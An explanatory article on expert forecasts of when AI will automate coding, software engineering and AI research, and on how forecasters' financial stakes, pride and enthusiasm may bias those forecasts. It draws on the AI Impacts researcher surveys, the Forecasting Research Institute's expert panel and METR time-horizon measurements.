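# Expert forecasts of AI automation of software engineering, and how forecasters' interests shape them

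## What is being forecast, and what the forecasters stand to gain

Forecasts of AI automation of software engineering are predictions of when artificial intelligence (AI) will write computer programs and what will then happen to the people who write them now. AI researchers, software engineers, company heads, economists and professional forecasters make them. Students use them to decide whether to learn programming, investors to value AI companies, and governments to plan for unemployment. Many forecasters stand to gain or lose something if others believe their forecast or if it comes true. What is at stake can be money, a job, standing among colleagues or a cause they support.

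Such predictions are nearly as old as AI. In 1960 Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer who later won a Nobel prize and the Turing Award, wrote an essay on whether machines would manage the corporation. His central forecast was that in "much less than twenty-five years" machines would be technically able to take over every human function in organisations (quoted in Langlois, 2002, *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*). Simon also wrote in the 1960s that the programming occupation was far more likely to "become extinct" than to become all-powerful, and that computers would increasingly program themselves (quoted in Andrew Ng, *Learn the Language of Software*).

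Simon worked on the problem himself. In 1961 he wrote the Heuristic Compiler, a program that turned a description of a short routine into code. Shrager, Pitman and Golec recovered the listing and ran it again in *Executable Archaeology of Programs That Model Programming* (2026). The part that worked from a description of the desired result had only two operations, "load" and "replace". In 1984, a year before the deadline implied by the 1960 forecast, Simon told a conference of software engineers that systems built this way were "almost toy systems".

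*Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"* (2026), a blog post by a computer science teacher, gives American labour statistics that count "computer programmers", who write code to somebody else's design, separately from "software developers", who also work out what to build. Each group numbered about 700,000 in 2000. By 2019 there were 425,000 programmers and 1.71 million developers. The figures do not show that self-programming computers caused either change. Whether Simon was wrong about programmers depends a good deal on what one takes his forecast to be about.

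### Four events that share one date

A forecaster who gives a year for AI "replacing programmers" may have any of these events in mind:

- **Coding automation:** AI writes the program text. A person may still decide what to build, check the result and release it.
- **Software engineering automation:** AI does the whole job, from deciding requirements to maintaining the running system.
- **Automation of AI research:** AI does the work of improving AI. It chooses experiments, writes and runs them, and interprets the results.
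- **Displacement:** people lose jobs, or employers never hire them, because machines do the work.

People have confused coding with the whole job since the first electronic computers. *Letting the "Computer Boys" Take Over* (Ensmenger, 2003) describes how textbooks of the late 1940s split programming into planning, which scientists would do, and coding, which they treated as clerical work. Later, promoters of the programming languages FORTRAN and COBOL hoped to remove the need for skilled programmers. The languages reduced tedium and transcription errors, but people still had to analyse the problem. In 1965 the industry analyst Willis Ware estimated that analysing and defining the problem took at least half of all programming hours.

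Brooks gave the best-known version of this division in *No Silver Bullet* (1986). He called shaping a program's concepts the essential work and expressing those concepts in code the accidental work. Doing the accidental work faster doesn't reduce the amount of essential work.

Suppose a piece of software takes a developer ten hours, of which coding takes three. The other seven go on finding out what the customer wants, designing, reviewing and testing. If AI makes the coding instant, the job still takes seven hours, so the developer works 1/0.7 = 1.43 times faster. In general, if coding takes a share *p* of the time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. If coding in this example became ten times faster instead of instant, the job would be 1.37 times faster. Ware estimates that coding could take at most half the hours, so instant coding would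 at best double the speed of the job. For instant coding to make the job ten times faster, coding would have to take up nine-tenths of the work.

The 30% is an illustration, and the calculation holds the other seven hours fixed. AI may shorten those hours too, by drafting designs or running tests, or lengthen them, since someone has to review code that no colleague wrote. Coding and thinking also overlap. Ensmenger recounts that the women who coded for ENIAC, an early American computer, often had to redo the mathematical analysis before their code would work. The arithmetic therefore gives no upper limit on what AI can do for software, but it does show that we can infer little from a correct forecast of coding automation about when the whole job will be automated.

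*What Next?*, a 1999 list of research goals for computing, proposed a strict test for automating the whole job of programming, in which a computer replaces the programming staff and produces a better result in no more time. Older promises of "automatic programming" had usually meant less. *Technical Dimensions of Programming Systems* (2023) cites the computer scientist David Parnas's remark that the phrase had always been a euphemism for programming in a higher-level language than programmers had at the time.

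AI research also depends on experiments, and instant coding would not shorten one that occupies thousands of computer chips for a week. But research code seldom has to serve customers for ten years. AI might therefore take over much of AI research either before or after it can do every software job, so the forecast date for one is a poor estimate of the other.

Displacement also depends on demand for software. In the example, the same software now needs 30% fewer hours of work. If customers respond to lower costs by ordering 43% more software, employers need about as many developers as before, and if they order twice as much, employers need more. In *The AI Labor Debate*, Tawil (2026) separates three premises behind a forecast of mass job loss: AI becomes able to do most of the tasks, employers adopt it quickly, and too few new jobs appear. A forecaster can accept the first and reject the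 other two. Feasibility, meaning whether a machine could do a job better and more cheaply than a person, is therefore distinct from adoption, meaning whether employers have put it to that use.

Simon drew that distinction in the same essay as his bold forecast. He wrote that the ability to build thinking machines "says nothing of how we shall use them". He imagined computers a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation. Employers would then use the computers for arithmetic, and the share of stenographers in the workforce would rise, even though computers were also faster at dictation.

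The terms "uplift" and "time horizon" recur in the forecasts. Uplift is how many times faster people work with AI than without it, so at an uplift of 2x, a task takes half the time. In the ten-hour example, the uplift is infinite on coding but 1.43x on the whole job, and a forecaster who quotes an uplift without naming the task could mean either. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated success rate, normally 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs, so an AI with a 50% time horizon of four hours succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours. This does not mean that the AI works for four hours, or that anyone would trust it with such a task unsupervised.

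The median forecast of a group is the middle one, with half of the other forecasts earlier and half later. If five people answer 2028, 2030, 2035, 2060 and "never", the median is 2035, which doesn't show how widely they disagree. A single forecaster's median is the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. A superforecaster is someone with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, usually on world events. That record is evidence of good judgement about probabilities, but it is weaker evidence about a technology whose decisive questions may take decades to settle.

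### The stakes and which way they push

The most obvious stake is money. Many employees of AI companies own shares in them, and those shares gain value if investors expect AI to do more work sooner. This gives the employees a reason to favour early dates for coding automation. Sellers of programming tools had a similar financial incentive long before. In 1981 a small British firm sold a program called The Last One, which its creator said would be the last program a human would need to write.

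It is much less clear how financial interests shape forecasts of job loss. Tawil places the heads of two leading AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, among the "alarmed", who expect AI to substitute for much white-collar labour within roughly a decade. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan are among the "excited", who expect AI to create more work than it removes. Both groups benefit if AI companies do well. Predicting mass redundancy advertises a powerful product but also invites regulation, while predicting plentiful new work is more likely to appeal to voters, so we cannot tell which prediction someone will make just from knowing that they own shares.

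Forecasters can also have a financial interest in predicting that programming will survive, though this doesn't make their arguments wrong. In his letter, Ng calls advice against learning to code some of the worst career advice ever given, and he promotes a video course on building applications with AI coding agents. *Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"* is by someone who teaches in a department where fewer students each year want to learn programming.

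Developers who fear for their jobs have a reason to prefer evidence that automation is far off. Psychologists call it motivated reasoning when people weigh evidence, often unknowingly, so that it supports what they want to be true. Fear can also have the opposite effect, since an anxious person may see a threat as closer than it is.

Pride in the difficulty of the work pushes forecasts more consistently towards late dates. Ensmenger shows that in the 1950s and 1960s, programmers gained pay and independence from the belief that programming was a creative gift. People often supported this belief with a study of only twelve subjects, in which the best programmer's code was 26 times more efficient than an average colleague's. Managers resented their dependence on these specialists and stood to gain if programming was easy. So did IBM, which advertised its language PL/1 with a young woman who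 used it happily despite having no programming experience. These groups reached opposite views of how much skill the same technology needed, and each view suited the people who held it.

Enthusiasm for AI affects who enters the field, before anyone has a salary to protect. People who expect fast progress in AI are more likely to make a career of it, so a survey of AI researchers has a selection effect, leaving out many of those who looked at the field and thought it hopeless. In AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, an analysis of an old collection of predictions, the median researcher working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of human ability, expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than the median of other AI researchers. The samples were small, as the collection's statements since 2000 came from 13 AGI researchers and 16 other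 AI researchers.

People committed to warning of danger also have a reason to favour early dates, because a threat five years away gets more attention than one fifty years away. Those who have built a career or reputation on the warning risk damaging it if the danger recedes. They also risk damaging it if they name a year and the predicted event doesn't happen, which gives them a reason to be cautious.

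One person can have several of these interests at once. An engineer at an AI company might own shares in it, have joined because AI seemed about to change everything, take pride in writing difficult code, and be among the first to lose their job if the company's product worked as promised. The shares and enthusiasm favour forecasting an early date for automation, while the pride and probably the fear of losing the job favour a late one. Nobody outside can work out the net effect, so we can't correct a forecast from a list of the forecaster's interests alone.

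### Looking for a stake in the answers

One can compare forecasters who stand to gain different amounts from AI. In each comparison, expertise is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out, because the people with the most to gain from AI are often those who know the most about it.

One way to look for bias is to ask groups with different stakes the same question. If shareholders give earlier dates than people without shares, the shares may be the reason, but the groups also differ in knowledge. AI Impacts concedes that expertise is hard to rule out as the cause of the two-decade gap between AGI researchers and their colleagues, so it treats the gap as a probable upper limit on the bias. Futurists, who need no technical training in AI, were slightly more optimistic than the AGI researchers. This is evidence against expertise as the cause, but weak evidence, because the data include only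 six futurists after 2000. The question must also be worded the same way for each group, or one may forecast when coding will be automated while the other forecasts when the whole job will be.

Comparing forecasts with outcomes is the fairest test of expertise, since insiders who really know more should be more accurate. But it is slow, and it needs questions whose answers can't be disputed afterwards. Langlois notes that in a 1994 interview Simon maintained all his predictions had come true except the one about a computer beating the world chess champion, which was off by a factor of four. Langlois thought it debatable whether computers had yet "duplicated" human problem-solving at all. Even a clear result doesn't show whether a forecaster's interests shaped the forecast. Forecasters with a stake can be right, and people make honest mistakes; developers have misjudged even their own speed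 with AI. A stake becomes a plausible explanation when many forecasters who have it err in the direction that suits them and people without it do not.

One way to test whether a financial stake affects forecasts is to compare one person's forecasts before and after the stake changes, such as when a researcher joins an AI company, or leaves it and sells the shares. This holds training and temperament roughly constant, which comparisons between groups cannot do. But a new employee tends to receive shares and see unreleased systems at about the same time, so either could explain a shift towards earlier dates. The person may also have taken the job because they had already come to expect fast progress. Opinions can change without any change of stake, too. Simon's view of program-writing programs cooled between 1960 and 1984, and the two decades of results he saw in that time are enough to explain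 it.

A company head who promises investors full automation within a year, while telling colleagues that it will take five, is exaggerating. Outsiders rarely hear the private statements, and those that leak are seldom a fair sample. Public and private forecasts can also differ for innocent reasons, such as confidential results that the speaker may not disclose. Consistency is only weak evidence that a forecast is unbiased, because experts whose interests have shaped their beliefs will sincerely say the same thing in public and in private, just as experts who are right will.

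## Surveys of machine-learning researchers since 2016

Since 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, and a changing team of colleagues have repeatedly asked people who publish machine-learning research when AI will be able to do human work. The respondents have several of the interests just described. They chose the field, a minority work in industry, and they had to predict when jobs including their own would be automated.

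### Who answered

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first survey. The team contacted all 1,634 researchers they could reach who had published at the 2015 meetings of NIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 (21%) replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) covers the next two surveys. The second, in 2022, went to half the researchers who had published at the same two conferences, and 738 (17%) replied. The third, in October 2023, added four more publication venues and received replies from 2,778 people, 15% of those with a working address.

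Five in six of the people contacted did not reply, and those who did may hold unusual views. The team tried to prevent this by describing the subject in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress", and in 2023 by paying $50 for about sixteen minutes' work. They also looked up public information on 369 people who answered in 2023 and 589 who did not. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average person contacted, and industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Only 7.6% of respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to when machines would match people, so the survey did not attract only people with a strong interest in the question.

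Grace and colleagues conclude that participation bias is probably small. Most of the traits they collected had no significant association with the dates people gave. However, they could only check traits that a stranger can look up. The shortage of industry researchers also matters, because they are the most likely to own shares in an AI company.

The surveyors have interests too. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also pay for work on the dangers of AI, funded the later rounds. The team published its questions and anonymised data so that outsiders can check the analysis, and at least one has done so.

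### The dates

Grace's team asked about the automation of all work in two ways. Some respondents estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation. The team told both groups to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury.

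| Year with a 50% chance | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines better at every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Every occupation fully automatable | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

Each respondent supplied three points, such as the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of the event. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's points, averaged the curves, and reported the year in which the average reached 50%, rather than an ordinary median. If five people are certain that something will happen by 2100 and five are certain that it won't, the average for 2100 is 50%, even though none of them gave that probability.

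Respondents to the question about occupations first dated four particular jobs. The 2016 paper gives the results by the region where people took their first degree, in years from 2016:

| | Europe | North America | Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 13 | 11 | 10 |
| Retail salesperson | 19 | 20 | 10 |
| Surgeon | 46 | 41 | 31 |
| AI researcher | 80 | 124 | 109 |
| Every occupation | 131 | 169 | 104 |

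In the 2016 survey, the combined forecast for all regions was 2027 for truck driver, 2031 for retail salesperson and 2053 for surgeon. The regional forecasts for AI researcher ranged from 2096 to 2140. The order was much the same in 2023. Grace and colleagues show the 2023 dates only on a chart, where retail salesperson comes first, then truck driver at about 2035, then surgeon and AI researcher, both after 2050.

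The dates for coding were far earlier. In 2016 respondents expected that AI would take 8.2 years to be able to write clean Python code for simple jobs such as sorting a list. Language models were doing this on request by 2023. Respondents to that year's survey saw at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could build a website that takes payments, from a specification and without further human help. They gave the same forecast for fine-tuning a language model, which means training an existing model further to improve it at something. They expected AI to find and patch a security flaw in a widely used open-source program within ten years. In all these tasks someone else has already decided what to build or fix, so the forecasts concern the automation of coding and provide little information about software engineering as a whole.

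The preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) lists the six tasks out of 39 that respondents thought would take AI more than a decade to achieve. Two are in AI research. Respondents expected it to be 12 years before AI could replicate a published machine-learning study, and 19 before it could carry out a new study and write a paper good enough for a leading conference. They expected routinely proving publishable theorems to take 22 years and solving a famous open problem in mathematics to take 27, or until 2050. The other two tasks were working out the physical laws of a virtual world and wiring a house.

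The forecast dates for mathematics had already moved much earlier since the first survey. In 2016 respondents expected AI to take about 43 years to prove publishable theorems and 34 years to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students. By 2023 respondents expected AI to match the best Putnam entrants within ten years. Nine months after that survey, as Grace and colleagues note, the AI system AlphaProof won a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. The forecast for the payment site looks late, if anything, since the best models of 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

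Forecasts that were too early are harder to confirm, but respondents have moved their dates later for some physical work. The forecast date for automating truck driving moved from 2027 in the first survey to about 2035 in the third. Of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues could compare between 2016 and the later rounds, 15 had their forecast dates moved later.

The surveys are best read as a record of what researchers believed at the time, and those who answered in 2023 may have since changed their minds. Between 2023 and 2025, the median forecast for the arrival of general AI on Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts, moved from 2039 to 2031. Forecasting panels have also polled experts more recently than the surveys.

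### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

The 2023 dates for tasks and occupations are 69 years apart, although they seem to describe nearly the same event. An occupation is a set of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but respondents in all three surveys put it more than sixty years later.

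The question about tasks covered every task, including finding out what the customer wants, so the difference between coding and a developer's whole job doesn't explain the gap.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the forecasts for tasks and occupations differ, but they suggest several possible causes. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People may think of physical work when they hear "occupation" but not when they hear "task". Some may have answered about adoption despite being told not to, imagining when employers would replace the last worker.

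The order of the questions may also matter. Respondents to the occupation version first estimated when the jobs of surgeons and AI researchers would be automated, then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated, and only then estimated when full automation would arrive. They therefore had a hard case in mind when they reached the final question, unlike people asked about tasks.

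Answers to the two wordings also conflict on individual jobs. In the 2023 results, the forecast dates for automating surgeons and AI researchers are both later than the date by which machines would be better than people at every task, including surgery and AI research.

A subtler change of wording also had a large effect. Half the respondents gave years for set probabilities ("in how many years will the chance be 50%?"), and the other half gave probabilities for set years ("how likely is it within 40 years?"). A person with settled beliefs would give matching answers to both. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the raw 2023 data and found that the median person asked for years put the 50% point for every task 20 years away, while the median person asked for probabilities gave a 50% chance within 40 years. For occupations, the first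 group put the 50% point 70 years away, while the second gave only a 10% chance within 50 years.

Nobody knows which form produces better forecasts, and Grace's team gives them equal weight. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues found the same effect in a separate 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). Respondents given probabilities gave dates 57% closer than those given years. The form of the question does not change anyone's stake in the answer. A twenty-year gap between two groups of forecasters is therefore uninformative unless both answered the same question in the same form.

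Adamczewski also found that respondents were sharply divided about occupations. For 2080 and 2100, one large cluster gave full automation almost no chance and another thought it nearly certain, so 2116 represents few respondents' views. When he pooled the answers about tasks and occupations and used the median probability for each year instead of the average, the 50% point was 2073.

People who quote the survey can also choose between its two headline dates, 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. A writer who wants AI to seem close, whether to sell it or to warn about it, can quote 2047 accurately and leave out 2116. Adamczewski checked the first twenty articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the preprint and found that seven reported at least one of the dates. Six gave only the date for tasks, one gave both, and none gave only the date for occupations. Seven articles are too few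 to establish much, and writers may have picked the date that comes first in the paper's summary.

### Whether researchers put their own job last

The 2016 dates look like professional pride. AI researchers thought that machines would replace surgeons within about half a century but would need roughly a century to replace AI researchers. Other answers from 2023 seem to fit this explanation. When respondents named an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated, the largest group of answers (91) fell under "Computer and Mathematical", the category in American job statistics that includes AI researchers. Respondents also skipped one of the questions about AI researchers more often than any other question in the survey. Of those who saw it, 90% answered, compared with an average of 96%.

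This evidence is weaker than it first appears. The category also includes programmers, statisticians and mathematicians, and respondents had estimated shortly before when the job of "AI researcher" would be automated, which may have put it in their minds. The next groups were the natural and social sciences with 77 answers, healthcare with 56, management with 49, and arts and media with 39. Even among the five most popular categories, seven answers in ten named a field other than the respondents' own. The skipped question may have made people uncomfortable, or it may just have been hard.

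The changes in the forecasts also fit the theory poorly. Between 2016 and the later surveys, respondents moved their dates for automating truck drivers, salespeople and surgeons later, and their date for AI researchers earlier. Among respondents asked to give a number of years, the 50% date for AI researchers moved about 22 years earlier between 2022 and 2023 alone, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. The date for surgeons moved six years earlier, and the date for truck drivers hardly changed. Respondents did not hold on to a belief that their own job was safe, although a distant date has more room to move earlier, and people can overrate their own work while still learning from events.

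Forecasters also have a reason unrelated to pride for expecting AI research to be automated late. A machine that can choose research questions, run the experiments and interpret the results could presumably also work on the problems that prevent other jobs from being automated, such as the need for better surgical robots. Automating AI research would then provide the means to automate most other things, so a careful forecaster would place it near the end of the list.

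The 2016 answers do not fit this reasoning, which implies that full automation should follow soon after the automation of AI research. Respondents educated in Europe left about 51 years between the two, and those educated in North America left about 45. Those educated in Asia dated the automation of AI researchers about five years after that of every occupation, which is impossible, since AI research is an occupation. Asked about the argument that AI doing nearly all research would make technology advance more than ten times faster within five years, the median respondent in each survey gave it about an even chance of being broadly correct.

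A weaker version of the innocent explanation is still possible. Research may need a broader range of abilities than driving or selling, so that it is automated later than those jobs without setting off the automation of everything else. The forecasts for single tasks fit this version fairly well. Respondents in 2023 thought that AI could carry out a study and write it up for a leading conference by 2042. This is most of what the public sees of an AI researcher's job, and respondents expected it at least eight years before AI could do the whole job. The rest of the job, which includes choosing which questions are worth answering and training students, may be hard to automate. Or the later date may come from the same quirk of wording that generally makes forecasts for occupations later than forecasts for tasks.

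If researchers gave late dates only out of pride in their own job, their forecasts for other people's intellectual work should have been about right. But respondents in 2023 dated the Putnam mathematics milestone more than fifteen years earlier than respondents in 2016 had, which suggests that the 2016 date was much too late. People can apparently overestimate how hard a kind of thinking is for machines even when their jobs don't depend on it. This evidence is limited, because machine-learning researchers use a lot of mathematics and may take pride in it too.

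A better test would ask surgeons and truck drivers the same questions. Pride would be a good explanation for both surgeons' and AI researchers' answers if surgeons expected AI researchers to be automated first and surgeons last, but a poor one if surgeons agreed that AI research would be automated after surgery. Grace's surveys include only AI researchers, so they cannot show whether researchers overrate their own work or judge it correctly.

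### Enthusiasm for the field

AI Impacts argues that researchers' enthusiasm makes their forecast dates too early, whereas pride would make them too late. In its account, people hopeful about AI are the most likely to enter the field, so the average expert gives an earlier date than an equally well-informed person chosen at random would.

Suppose that a large class of students all know the same facts about AI, but their temperaments differ, so their forecasts for human-level AI are spread evenly between 2040 and 2100, with a median of 2070. If only the students with forecasts before 2070 go into AI research, the median among researchers will be 2055, fifteen years earlier than that of the class, even though nobody has learned anything new, lied or stood to gain.

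The same process can repeat inside the field, because the researchers who expect human-level AI soonest are the most likely to work on general AI. AI Impacts gives this interpretation of the gap of about two decades between the forecasts of general-AI researchers and those of other AI researchers. It expected published forecasts to be too early by something on the order of decades, because four-fifths of the surveys it had recorded were aimed at one of these two groups.

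The evidence since then is mixed. The date forecast in 2016 for the Putnam competition was later revised, which suggests an error in the other direction. Toby Walsh's 2017 survey found that the public expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than experts did, whereas under the theory outsiders should expect it later. General-AI researchers may also know more about what a general system would need.

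In the summer of 2018, Ross Gruetzemacher and two colleagues at Auburn University surveyed randomly chosen attendees at two mainstream AI conferences in Stockholm and a conference on human-level AI in Prague. They asked everyone the same questions and compared the groups' answers (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019, *Forecasting Transformative AI*). They received 164 complete responses, 45 of them from Prague. The median respondent expected that in 25 years AI would be able to do 90% of the tasks people are paid for, and that in 50 years it would be able to do 99%.

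The researchers then estimated how much each respondent's role, region, sex and conference affected the forecast date. Attendees of the Prague conference expected systems able to do at least 90% of human tasks in about half as many years as comparable respondents in Stockholm did.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues also report that the Prague group was less uncertain, because the span between its 10% and 90% dates was narrower. But the time until those dates was also shorter, by roughly the same proportion, as one would expect if the group had the same doubts on a shorter timescale. The narrower span is therefore little evidence that the group was unusually confident.

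The same analysis comes close to testing the effect of financial interest, because it separates company founders from students, academics, researchers, engineers and executives. For AI able to do half of all human tasks, students and researchers gave dates about twice as far away as founders did. Founders may also know more than students about what companies are about to automate. If the groups did not really differ, gaps of that size would arise by chance seven to nine times in a hundred, and the more advanced systems show no clear pattern. All the characteristics together accounted for at most 16% of the variation in dates.

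A much older poll bears on a different kind of selection, between experts who volunteer a prediction and those who give one when asked. In the early 1970s Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, asked people working in or near AI at a London lecture series when machines would reach adult human intelligence. According to Stuart's *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, nobody chose five years, one person chose ten, 16 chose twenty, 20 chose fifty, and 26 chose more than fifty. Nearly three-quarters expected to wait at least half a century, whereas experts who volunteered published predictions tended to give earlier dates.

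This would happen if bold forecasts bring attention and cautious people keep quiet, but also if the people who speak up have studied the question most. The cautious majority in London turned out to be more accurate than the 17 who expected human-level machines by the early 1990s. But Stuart describes the poll as a single data point, and the published predictions it is compared with come from many different years, when the state of AI was different.

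In all these comparisons, people chose their own group, and both their knowledge and their hopes influenced the choice. An independent measure of knowledge would help separate the two. The closest measure in Grace's surveys is professional standing, and neither citation count nor career length predicted the dates people gave. This suggests that general expertise in machine learning doesn't shift forecasts much in either direction, though citations measure research success rather than insight into where the field is going.

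In 2016, respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to be better than humans at every task in 30 years, while those who took theirs in North America expected it in 74. That gap is more than twice as large as the one between general-AI researchers and their colleagues. By 2023, the Asian-educated group expected it only 11 years earlier than everyone else. Nobody has shown that one group knew more or had more money at stake, and differences in outlook or in how people read the question could explain the gap.

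Surveying the same people over time avoids the problem of self-selected groups. For their 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues contacted 2,652 conference authors, of whom 524 replied and 296 gave usable forecasts. They also contacted people who had answered in 2016 and could match 49 of them to their earlier answers. This group's forecast date for machines outperforming humans at every task moved from 2062 in the first survey to 2076 in the second. With so few people, the change could be chance, but it gives no sign that three more years of working in AI had made these researchers more optimistic about it. Zhang and colleagues did not compare those who had since joined an AI company with those who had not, which would reveal an effect of money.

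## A standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters

Zhang and colleagues could follow only 49 people from one survey to the next. In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions and how accurately, began surveying a much larger group about once a month. It plans to run this panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), for at least three years. The institute repeats some questions to see who has changed their mind, and scores the answers once the outcomes are known.

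### Who answers, and what they are paid for

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's first three rounds, called waves. The panel then had 339 experts, drawn from computer scientists who work on AI, economists, people in the AI industry, and policy researchers. The institute looked for people policymakers might consult, such as heavily cited scientists and technical staff at leading AI companies. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions. Open Philanthropy, which helped pay for Grace's surveys, also funds this work.

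People in industry were the hardest to recruit. Of the 1,640 on the institute's lists, 57 (3.5%) had completed a survey, compared with 8% to 11% in each of the other fields. The institute gives more weight to answers from under-represented groups, but this weighting did not change its main results. Like Grace's checks, it can correct only for traits that a stranger can look up.

Each question comes with written rules for settling it, and panellists earn more for accurate forecasts. The institute calculates the payment so that panellists can expect to earn the most by reporting what they believe. Under the simplest such method, the Brier score, the penalty is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a panellist believes an event has a 20% chance, answering 20% gives an average penalty of 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8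 × 0.2² = 0.16, while answering 50% to make AI look more impressive raises it to 0.25.

Paying for accuracy discourages people from deliberately exaggerating, at least on questions whose answers will be known soon. It does less to prevent motivated reasoning. An engineer who owns shares in an AI company gains almost nothing by skewing one answer among hundreds, so if the shares affect the answer at all, it is probably by influencing what the engineer believes. Payment gives people a reason to examine such beliefs, but they may still hold them sincerely.

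Superforecasters are the comparison group. Most of them qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a world politics forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency. Few have a career in AI, so they have little to gain from rapid progress in the field. They also spent more time on the surveys. In the first three waves, the median superforecaster took 90 minutes on each survey, compared with 44 minutes for the median expert. If financial interests or enthusiasm lead experts to predict dates that are too early, superforecasters should predict later dates and prove more accurate.

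Superforecasters do have a stake in one kind of question, which is when AI will forecast as well as they do. The institute asked about this in wave 5. Good Judgment, the company that maintains the list of superforecasters, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the institute's summary of the answers leaves out the nuance of the full report.

In the first three waves, experts and superforecasters mostly agreed, and where they differed, the experts usually expected more progress. Murphy and colleagues also compared the four kinds of expert. If owning shares or being enthusiastic about an employer's product strongly affected forecasts, people in industry should have expected faster progress than economists did. But the differences were small, and only 32 of 408 comparisons between pairs of groups were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce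 about 20. However, only 20 of the 76 panellists whose current job was in industry worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. In a group that small, a moderate bias among the people with the most valuable shares could easily go unnoticed.

### A coding benchmark and junior hiring

The panel's Wave 4 survey ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports its forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, almost five years earlier than the median expert expected.

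A reader commenting on the institute's post argues that the gap between GPT-5.2 and the earlier models is smaller than the scores suggest. There were only fifteen problems. When the panel answered, the four best models had each solved one, but together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five, which raised the number solved by at least one model from three to five.

The experts' forecast of 14% means solving about two of the fifteen problems. A model with an underlying success rate of 14% would solve five or more by luck about one time in twenty. The question counts the best score by any model, which makes a lucky high score more likely. The problems also change over time, and the institute acknowledges that scores on later sets may be lower. The result is good evidence that the median forecast was too low, but poor evidence of by how much. Panellists could see the rules, so a careful forecaster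 would have allowed for a lucky high score.

The panel was far from unanimous, and a quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030.

The institute also asked about one form of displacement, in which employers stop hiring beginners. At the fifteen largest technology companies, about 7% of new recruits had a year's experience or less, down from 15% in both 2019 and 2023. The median expert expected the share to stay near 7% until 2040, while the median superforecaster expected it to recover to 10%. Some panellists thought companies would use AI and contractors in place of beginners, and others pointed to the state of the economy. The forecast covers only the mix of recruits, so the share would not change if companies halved their hiring at every level.

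### Eight-hour software tasks

The panel has also forecast AI systems' time horizons, as measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and takes the average time of those who succeed as the task's length. It then runs an AI system on each task several times and fits a curve showing how the system's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

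The people METR pays to do its tasks start without knowing the project, as a new employee would. Computers can score the tasks, and few require working with other people. METR therefore warns that an AI with an eight-hour horizon cannot necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day.

In wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute asked how long the 80% horizon would be by the end of the year and when it would reach eight hours. These median answers come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*:

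| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year by which eight hours is as likely as not | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

The longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, while panellists were still answering, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Less than three weeks after the survey opened, the record had passed the public's forecast for December and come within half an hour of the other two groups' forecasts.

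As a group, the experts seem to have expected the trend to slow sharply in 2027, although their two median answers need not come from the same person. Going from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours in December takes about 1.2 doublings in eight months. Reaching eight hours takes another 1.2 doublings, but the median expert allowed three or four years for that step. Superforecasters allowed between one and two years. If enthusiasm for AI were making experts' dates early, one would expect the superforecasters, who don't have careers in the field, to give a later date on this question, but they gave an earlier one.

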